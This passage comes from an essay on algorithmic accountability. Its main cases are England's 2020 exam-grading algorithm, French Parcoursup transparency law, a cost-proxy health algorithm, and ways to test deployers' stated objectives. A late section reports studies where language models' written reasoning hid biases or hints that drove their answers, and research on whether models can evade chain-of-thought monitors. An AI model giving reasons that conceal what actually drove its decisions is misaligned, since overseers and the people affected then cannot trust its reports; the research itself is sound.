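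Within two days of cancelling the exams, the government promised a distribution of grades similar to that of other years, in the Department for Education's press release of 20 March, *Further details on exams and grades announced*. On 31 March the education secretary made this an instruction. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual's chief regulator that Ofqual should ensure, as far as possible, that grades follow "a similar profile to that in previous years". The letter became public on 3 April (Department for Education, *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual*, 2020). When Ofqual opened a consultation on 15 April, it told Williamson that it was taking this aim into account (Ofqual, 2020).

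The consultation gives Coyle some support. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*, which reports the outcome, lists five aims for the model: to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, treat as many pupils as possible in the same way, avoid systematically favouring any group, be practical for exam boards, and be easy to explain. Matching past results is not on the list, although Williamson had ordered it. Ofqual wrote that the five aims had to be balanced against each other but did not say how much weight each should get. Eighty-nine per cent of respondents agreed with the aims, though agreeing did not commit them to any particular trade-off.

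In the same consultation, Ofqual did ask about the choice that later caused the trouble, its proposal to give a school's past results more weight than its teachers' grades. Of the respondents, 54 per cent agreed and 33 per cent disagreed. On 22 May Ofqual (2020) announced that it would adopt the proposal and ignore any trend of improvement at a school. The method was therefore public in outline almost three months before results day.

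Some respondents also warned that the model would be unfair to pupils who excelled at schools where earlier pupils had done badly, a warning Coyle thought secrecy had prevented. Ofqual accepted that the model "cannot reflect the possibility of individual students doing better or worse" than the statistics predicted. It answered that disappointed pupils could sit an exam in the autumn. A-level exams began on 5 October, too late for most people hoping to start university that term.

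The public knew the objective, then, but nobody told them how many pupils like the biologist there might be, or which schools they attended. On 27 July, in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020), Collier wrote only that "a substantial number of students" would have at least one adjusted grade. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a later review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, found that the regulators had mostly tested whether people accepted the process, and not how they would react to its effect on individuals. Examples of a dozen invented pupils with their calculated grades would probably have been more useful to the public than the list of aims.

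Williamson's instruction also left open whose grades should be lowered. It limited the national total, and Ofqual could have met that limit by lowering every school's grades by the same amount. Schools that had predicted honestly would then have lost as much as those that had been generous. Using each school's history protected the honest schools but disadvantaged pupils who were much better than their predecessors. This is a defensible choice about which error to tolerate, but the instruction to avoid grade inflation did not require it.

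### Reasons for holding back the details

Public bodies can have better reasons than embarrassment for not stating their objectives. Coyle attributed the silence to political compromise, and Sunstein similarly defended agreements that leave principles unstated. This fits the English case in one respect, because nearly everyone could support both stable national results and an accurate grade for each pupil until the calculation showed that some pupils would have to give up an accurate grade to keep national results stable.

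Ofqual also had practical reasons for not publishing the precise model early. Collier told heads that doing so would let some schools work out their results before others. The Office for Statistics Regulation adds that the regulators were short of time, did not want to make pupils anxious, and worried about how schools would respond when they submitted their grades. The worry about schools was sound, because a head who knew that a class of three would keep its teachers' grades had a strong incentive to predict three A*s. But schools had submitted their grades by the middle of June, and after that Ofqual could have let outside statisticians examine the model without tempting schools to inflate grades.

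Pupils could find out little for themselves. Data protection law has an exemption for exam results, so schools did not have to reveal a pupil's predicted grade or rank before results day, and Ofqual treated inappropriate disclosure as possible malpractice. Ofqual (2020) also maintained in its privacy statement that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because teachers produced the rankings and exam board staff signed off the results. The data protection regulator repeated this position in a statement to Computer Weekly and told pupils to raise concerns with the exam boards first.

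Teachers did more than the Uber reviewers whose work a Dutch court called symbolic, because their ranking decided who came first in biology. But in a class of 20, the formula alone decided how many A*s there were, and the teachers' view that there should be one had no effect. So the part of the decision that mattered for the top pupil, whether there was an A* to get, was automatic.

Appeals offered little more. Williamson had asked for a process that checked whether the exam boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly, and in the biologist's case they had. A week before results day, Ofqual issued guidance that allowed a school to appeal if the model had affected unusually able pupils who fell outside the school's recent pattern of results. The biologist fits that description almost exactly. The higher education think tank HEPI, in *A-Levels 2020* (2020), welcomed the principle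 but thought most schools might find the requirements too hard to meet. Ofqual knew what kind of pupil the model would misgrade, and it left schools to find them afterwards. The statistics watchdog thought Ofqual should have examined such cases as part of its checks.

### Four days in August

The government abandoned the calculated grades four days after A-level results day, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Pupils received their teachers' grades unless the calculated grade was higher (Ofqual, *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used their own models, also went back to teachers' grades.

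This came about through pupils comparing their results with what their teachers had expected and newspapers finding the starkest cases, not through individual explanations. The technical report gave the formula and the thresholds, which helped people understand why it had happened, but a pupil who had lost her university place could see that something was wrong without them.

The reversal ended both the algorithm and the objective ministers had set for it, which was to keep the profile of grades similar to previous years. *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (Stacey, 2020) reports that the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose by 13 percentage points. Ministers accepted the largest jump on record rather than visible injustice to individuals. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" had been to believe the public would ever accept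 the system, BBC News reported in *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*.

Teachers' grades also harmed some pupils. Those whose schools had predicted cautiously now competed for university places with pupils whose schools had predicted less cautiously. But they had no downgraded results to show journalists, and nobody could identify them. The episode showed how much weight the government gave to a harm once people could see it, not how much weight each harm deserved. When exams were again impossible in 2021, Williamson said he would trust "teachers rather than algorithms".

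### The French right to the weights

Under French law, the biologist would have received a clearer answer. Article L.311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration applies when a public body bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm. The body must tell the person that it used one and, on request, explain the rules. A 2017 decree requires the explanation to cover how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and the parameters and, where appropriate, weights applied to the person's case.

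For an English pupil, that would have meant the four numbers in the formula. She would have seen a zero for her school's past A*s and a small adjustment for her year's GCSEs, and understood that the results of earlier pupils at her school had largely decided her grade. The law does not expressly require a public body to state its aims, but weights that the body has set by hand, like those in the Italian couriers' score, are fairly good evidence of what it values.

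On Parcoursup, France's national platform for university admissions, staff at each course rank its applicants, and a central algorithm uses the rankings to send out offers every day. The ministry publishes the central algorithm's code, according to a ministerial answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. This code shows how a place passes to the next person on a list, but not how staff ranked the applicants.

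A course with thousands of applicants may well use a spreadsheet for a first ranking. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 12 and 16. The first applicant averages 14.5 and the second 13 if mathematics counts three times as much as French, but they average 13 and 14 if the subjects count equally. Their order depends on the weights, which the central code does not contain.

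When parliament created Parcoursup in 2018, it exempted these local methods from the ordinary duty. Under Article L.612-3 of the Education Code, a university satisfies that duty if it tells applicants that they may ask for the criteria, the way it examined their applications and the educational reasons for its decision. An applicant can learn why a course rejected her, but has no clear right to the formula or its weights. The exemption's stated purpose is to protect the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations.

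The student union UNEF thought this reason spurious. Its lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020) that choosing an algorithm is not part of deliberating over applicants, so disclosing the algorithm would not disclose the deliberations. He is right about a committee that fixes its weights before it opens the files. But a committee that runs the spreadsheet, dislikes the result and changes the weights is using the formula to deliberate. An applicant who saw the final version would learn something of what the members had discussed, though such a committee also has the most to explain.

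### What the French courts allowed

The student union UNEF asked universities for their methods and source code, but they refused or did not reply. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in a case about the University of the Antilles that the 2018 law reserved this information for applicants, so a union had no right to it. The ruling let each applicant ask about her own file but kept the method from UNEF, the organisation best placed to compare hundreds of answers.

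The union then challenged the exemption itself. In a dispute over the University of La Réunion's failure to answer a request for its algorithms, the Conseil d'État (2020) referred the challenge to the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether laws are constitutional. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) identifies the disputed clause as the last paragraph of the first part of Article L.612-3.

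The judges recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents and held that every institution must publish its criteria once it has examined the applications. AFP's *Parcoursup* (2020) reports that each institution must also state whether it used algorithms. But the judges left the exemption in place. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry interpreted the ruling as confirming that selection committees need not reveal all their documents.

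The public therefore gained a list of criteria, but the duty did not cover their weights. A course can truthfully report that it considered marks in mathematics and French and used a spreadsheet, but neither applicant in the example could tell from this which of them the course preferred, or why.

### The applicant's school

The most contentious French criterion was the school an applicant had attended, which had also decided grades in England. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported in February 2020 that some courses took it into account. It also found that the admissions procedure still lacked transparency, as a member of parliament recalled in a question on the Assemblée nationale website.

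A course can have a good reason to consider an applicant's school. French applicants compete largely on marks from their own teachers, and some teachers mark more strictly than others. If pupils at one school average 14 in class and 14 in the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam, while those at another average 14 in class and 11 in the exam, a class mark of 14 from the first school is better evidence of ability. A course might also favour the first school because it is famous, and the course's published criteria would list "school" in either case.

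The auditors proposed a way to correct for strict marking without giving credit for a school's reputation. Admissions staff would no longer see the school's name, but could use the gap between its pupils' class marks and their exam results. Staff who wanted to consider reputation would have to openly ask for that information. An outstanding pupil at a school with generous teachers would still lose marks because of her classmates, much as the English biologist lost her A* because of earlier pupils at her school.

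This disclosure did more than any other French one to specify what a selection system should count, and it came from an audit. An applicant who asked why a course had rejected her would have had little chance of learning that the course treated some schools differently from others.

### What universities publish now

Courses now publish more than 11,000 reports a year, according to a ministry answer on the Assemblée nationale website. Each report describes the past year's selection in prose and a summary table, with the data the course used and the criteria it applied. A decree of February 2021 requires courses to put these reports on Parcoursup, where anyone can read them on the course's page. Applicants can also see the general criteria when the platform opens, before they apply.

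According to an answer on the Assemblée nationale website, members of parliament who evaluated the system in July 2020 thought that these general criteria and the later reports together struck a reasonable balance. That is a fair judgement for applicants deciding where to apply, who can find out whether a course considers mathematics. A researcher who wants to know whether the course is selecting the students most likely to pass or trying to widen access would need the weights, and preferably the rankings too. The 2018 law promised both access for all and more success for students, and the same list of criteria can serve either aim.

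The number of reports does not show whether publication made any course change its criteria. Comparing one course's reports over several years would help, but a course can remove a criterion from the table in its report and still use it to rank applicants. If a course replaced "school attended" with "quality of the application", an outsider could tell whether more than the wording had changed only by comparing how the course ranked applicants with similar marks from different schools.

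## Testing whether stated reasons match what a system optimises

If a French university announces that it no longer considers applicants' schools, outsiders can check this only by looking at whom it ranks highly. Most reasons that organisations give under explanation mandates must likewise be checked against what the system does. Even if the fact a reason names did lower someone's score, the deployer may have picked that reason over a more embarrassing one, or the system may be optimising for something that none of its criteria reveal.

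### A health programme that predicted costs

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns the American programme of extra care that used patients' costs as a proxy for need. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared the algorithm's scores with patients' spending and health. The study used the records of almost 50,000 patients, 6,079 of whom identified as Black, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The algorithm used each patient's care in one year, such as visits to cardiologists and the number of X-rays, to predict total spending on that patient in the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

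If the law had required the programme to give reasons to a patient it left out, it could have told her that she had seen few specialists, had no recent X-rays and had not been in hospital. These reasons would have been accurate, and they would seem to describe someone in fair health, but they also fit someone with untreated diabetes who cannot get an appointment. A system built to predict illness would have used many of the same criteria, so she could not have told from the reasons whether the designers had chosen to predict illness.

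The researchers instead compared the scores with patients' spending and health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm looked unbiased as a predictor of spending. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

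The same check would work on other systems. Someone who suspects that a credit score predicts profit rather than default can group borrowers by score and see which outcome it tracks more closely. This requires scores and both outcomes for a large number of borrowers, which a refused applicant doesn't have. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have such data either, because companies keep widely used algorithms secret.

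The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target variable that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. A health system that mainly wanted to save money would have had a reason to keep the old version. A health system's choice between the two versions would therefore have been better evidence of its real objective than any explanation of a patient's score.

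### Errors as evidence of a deployer's priorities

Few outsiders will ever get data as good as Obermeyer's. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes that deployers should routinely publish a table of their systems' mistakes, a much smaller disclosure.

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another who cannot easily see how well the job is done. Cofone and Strandburg treat deployers as agents of the public. This naturally describes a government agency, but they also apply it to private lenders and employers because the law gives these firms duties to the public, such as not discriminating. Deployers are imperfect agents, since they pay to improve a system while other people bear much of the harm from its errors. A lender might therefore settle for a cheap proxy, or work hard on the errors its managers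 notice and neglect the rest. Automation does not remove this temptation. Amazon once trained a CV-screening tool on its own past hiring, so the preference for men moved from the recruiters' decisions into the tool's design.

Secrecy makes such choices harder to detect. Deployers usually defend it by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that either worry can be genuine, but a deployer with a bad system to hide would give the same reasons. They argue that gaming is a serious risk only under four conditions:

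- the proxy is loose enough to leave room for it;
- the disclosure concerns facts that people can change;
- changing them is cheap enough to be worthwhile;
- the change makes people look more deserving without making them so.

A target variable does not meet the second condition, because the designer chooses it and applicants cannot alter it. Under an explanation mandate, fear of gaming is therefore a poor excuse for withholding the target variable, even when it justifies withholding a cut-off.

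The table of mistakes, called an error profile, records for each social group how often a system wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly turns them down. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups, and three-quarters of each group would repay.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 570 | 132 | 702 |
| Would repay, refused | 30 | 18 | 48 |
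| Would default, refused | 150 | 48 | 198 |
| Would default, approved | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The lender makes the wrong decision on 10 per cent of applicants in each group, and overall it wrongly refuses nearly as many people as it wrongly approves. But it refuses 5 per cent of the good payers in group A (30 of 600) and 12 per cent of those in group B (18 of 150). It approves 25 per cent of the people in group A who will default, and only 4 per cent of those in group B. When in doubt, it tends to lend to people in group A and refuse people in group B. Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, as a real example. Its overall error rates for Black and white defendants were similar, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

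Letters to the refused applicants would not reveal this pattern. A good payer in each group could receive a letter citing a short credit history, and both letters could be accurate.

The error profile cannot show why the pattern exists. The lender may have set a stricter cut-off for group B, or it may apply one cut-off to a score that underrates group B because credit agencies hold less data on its members. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume in favour of more disclosure when the profile shows a large disparity between groups or an unexplained excess of one kind of error. The deployer could rebut that presumption by justifying the pattern. If it failed, it would have to reveal more about the design, either to the public or, where gaming or trade secrets were a real concern, to an auditor, regulator or court.

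Some imbalances between types of error are easy to justify. Criminal courts are supposed to free several guilty people rather than convict one innocent person, and wrongly denying a hungry family food stamps probably does more harm than wrongly granting them. The ratio of errors is therefore a clue to how heavily the system's objective weights each type.

Regulators can also use the profile to test a deployer's excuses. The lender in the table already approves a quarter of group A's future defaulters. If it refused to disclose anything for fear of approving bad risks, a regulator could reasonably ask why it already approves so many.

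One difficulty with the proposal is that the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the second row. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, checking past decisions against later events, or at least using the designers' test data. They add that a deployer with no idea of its error rates has already failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can compare approval rates between groups without knowing which decisions were wrong.

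The second difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. If the manufacturer of the health algorithm had measured errors against patients' later costs, its table would have shown no problem for either race. Cofone and Strandburg avoid this in principle by defining a correct decision from society's point of view, but somebody other than the deployer has to say what the system is for before anyone can count its mistakes. Even then, the profile would not distinguish the two lenders that refused the same applicants for different reasons, because their errors would be identical.

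### Explanations aimed at a suspicion

A regulator with grounds for suspicion must still decide what to ask about. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box*, using a mathematical model of a regulator and a lender whose aims differ.

The lender builds a complex model that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also cares about something else, such as narrowing the gap between racial groups, or cares most about how the model will perform in a recession. The regulator knows the data but cannot understand a model with hundreds of variables, so it relies on a summary, a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. It chooses those variables and dictates their coefficients. The lender complies, and does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

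One of their examples shows why the choice of variables matters. Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether she has a credit line secured on her home. The credit line is a sign of reliability in good times but of risk in a bad economy. The lender and the regulator agree about past defaults, but the lender counts the credit line according to its average effect, while a regulator worried about recessions wants it to count against the applicant.

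Say that half of all applicants have defaulted before, 30 per cent have a home credit line, and either fact moves the score by the same amount. The variance that each fact contributes is then proportional to

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for past default, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the credit line.

A one-fact summary designed to convey as much as possible about the scores will therefore report past default. The regulator learns a lot about the model but nothing about the point in dispute.

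The general result has the same logic. Call the lender's preferred score *f* and the regulator's *g*. A general explanation uses the variables that best predict *f*. The best explanation for the regulator uses those that best predict the difference, *f* − *g*. If the dispute is about a gap between racial groups, these are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to. Blattner and colleagues also prove when a regulator should allow complex models at all. It should do so, rather than insist on a simple model that it can read in full, if

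the error left after explaining *f* − *g* < the error left after explaining *g*,

where each side uses only a few variables. Simple models are better when the two parties want very different things, or when their disagreement is too intricate to summarise.

To test this, they used the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict default within two years, and each summary had five variables. The researchers inferred people's race or ethnicity from names and addresses. They assumed that the lender approves anyone with at least an 85 per cent chance of repaying.

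| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates, percentage points | Gap in average predicted repayment, percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | About 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, with five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |

Both gaps favour non-minority applicants. The targeted explanation nearly eliminates the gap in approvals, and the complex model is still more accurate than the simple one. But the general explanation had already removed most of that gap, and the two explanations differ less on average scores. Some of the disparity could return at a different cut-off, or if the lender used the scores to set interest rates.

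In the second test, about recessions, the targeted explanation had an even smaller advantage. Its prediction error in bad times was 0.1555, compared with 0.1564 for the general explanation. The recession was also artificial, because a group of recently rejected card applicants were all made to default in bad times and repay in good ones. Both tests support the idea that targeting helps, but neither shows that it always helps much.

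The regulator in this model has far more power than someone who receives an explanation under most mandates. It reduces the gap by dictating coefficients, and only reading them would have changed nothing. It also knows what it wants and where the lender's aims are likely to differ. A targeted explanation is therefore good for testing a suspicion but much less likely to uncover an aim that nobody had thought of, and the prospect of uncovering such aims was part of the appeal of Coyle and Weller's argument. Lenders choose the principal reasons in a credit notice by how much they lowered one person's score, so those reasons don't target any suspicion.

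### When the deployer chooses the explanation

Blattner and colleagues let the regulator decide what the explanation covers, but most laws leave at least part of that decision to the deployer. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this discretion defeats the purpose of the most common technical method.

They target post-hoc explanations, which separate software generates after a complex model has made a decision. Some of these tools estimate how much each fact contributed, and others produce counterfactual explanations. An engineer looking for faults in her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has an incentive to choose an explanation that the applicant will find hard to contest, because the applicant may use it against the bank.

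A deployer can hide a factor in its decisions without lying. A bank's model might reject an applicant it would have approved if she had earned £5,000 more, if her oldest account had been two years older, or if she had lived in a different postcode. Each of these is a correct counterfactual explanation. If the bank tells her only about her income, she never learns about the postcode, which might have given her grounds for a discrimination claim. An examiner who tests the explanation by adding £5,000 to her income will find that the model approves her.

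Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing an explanation can at best show that the explanation is consistent with the decision. They argue that in more typical cases the explanation is redundant and an examiner would do better to test the decisions directly. In the example, an examiner who can change the income can also change the postcode.

They infer that a society unwilling to trust deployers with this much discretion would have to ban complex models and require interpretable ones. Blattner and colleagues are more optimistic about complex models, largely because their lender cannot choose which summary the regulator sees. The objection is also weaker against a simple points table such as SCHUFA's.

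### What language models leave out

Researchers also change one fact and watch the decision when they test language models that judge job or loan applications. These models seem to offer an unusually direct explanation, because they can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave commercial and open models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name, and asked whether to offer an interview. When they added realistic details, including a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. Earlier studies, by contrast, had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could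 remove bias. Where a bias appeared in the realistic tests, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. Models could also infer race from clues such as a college affiliation, and again the bias did not show in the text. An employer who read the reasons would have found an ordinary discussion of skills and experience.

Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of activity inside the open models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. The differences fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. This removed most of the effect, which is good evidence that race and gender had affected the decisions.

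*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, automates the search for unstated factors in decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, so testers need not know in advance which ones to look for. The software uses a language model to suggest factors, then creates versions of the same application that differ in one of them. It flags a factor that significantly changes the decisions but that the reasoning does not cite as a justification. The search found familiar biases such as gender and race, and some that nobody had specified, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. A method like this could identify which factors a targeted explanation should address.

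This search looks for factors that the reasoning omits, so it cannot show how often a model's reasons are right. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to measuring that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), although they used test questions rather than decisions about people. They put hints about the answers in the questions and counted how often a model that had relied on a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so a reader could not have relied on the reasoning of either model.

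*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. When the researchers made a task so hard that a model had to work through it in writing, the text showed what the model was doing. This probably helps little with CV screening, because a model can reject a CV without writing out any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues mention bias audits as a case where the text may be a rationalisation.

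Newer models have replaced many of those in these experiments, so the percentages may no longer apply. But the method does not depend on the model, so an employer could repeat it before using a new one.

The hiring results also complicate the idea that deployers hide their real objectives. An employer whose model prefers women may never have wanted that preference or known about it, because it came with software that another company trained. If a law required this employer to state its objective, it could honestly say that it wants to interview the best candidates, but that answer would not describe what the system does.

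### Rights to test a system

Researchers can run these experiments because they control the inputs. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving similar control to the people affected by the decisions. Someone refused a loan could submit altered versions of her application and see whether the answer changed. She would not need to file a lawsuit first, and the lender would not have to reveal its model's internals. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would run the tests for her.

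Stewart argues that understanding a decision is different from being able to challenge it. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check whether the score is right or how the system treated similar people. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they had obtained none.

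Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that access causes success. Eleven cases is also a small number, and another 17 without access were still going on. One researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline ones counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that. All six cases against online platforms failed even with full access, because an American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability.

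Comparing the results of many applicants can help show what a hiring system selects for. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used such a comparison to show that iTutorGroup's hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55, and it obtained a $365,000 settlement.

A single person's test would often reveal nothing. Suppose that changing the name on a CV lowers a candidate's chance of an interview from 50 to 38 per cent, and never helps anyone. If 100 candidates each tried both names once, about 88 would get the same answer twice and might conclude that the system was fair. A union or campaign group that pooled the tests would also see the 12 whose answers changed, much as pooled trip records revealed how Uber's share of fares varied.

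Altering an application also tests only the criteria. If a patient could have added cardiologist visits to her record, her score in the health programme would probably have risen, but it might also have risen in a system that predicted illness. To learn the target variable, she would have needed data on other patients' outcomes or records of how the designers built the system.

### What record-keeping changes

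Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to make deployers keep such records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, examine what happens inside organisations that keep them. They take the word "capture" from Philip Agre, who observed in the 1990s that companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. In their view, duties to keep records have a similar effect. An organisation has to decide which activities to document, divide them into recordable steps, and get its staff to work in those steps. The staff then begin to act with the record in mind.

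Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread. They also found tensions between what organisations wanted for themselves and what outside bodies required, and evidence that some employees resisted the new practices. Such a survey can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are elsewhere. The records may also create risks for other people, since a company that documents how its software monitors workers may end up storing more information about those workers.

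A system generates some records as it runs, such as logs of its decisions, while other records describe how people designed, tested and used it. Much of the evidence about an objective is in the second group, and a good part of that evidence is prose. A team that expects a regulator to read its reasons for choosing a target variable has much the same incentive to embellish them as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant. The training data are harder to embellish. If the column that a model learned to predict contains next year's medical bills, an examiner can see that the model predicts costs, even if the design document calls them "patient need".
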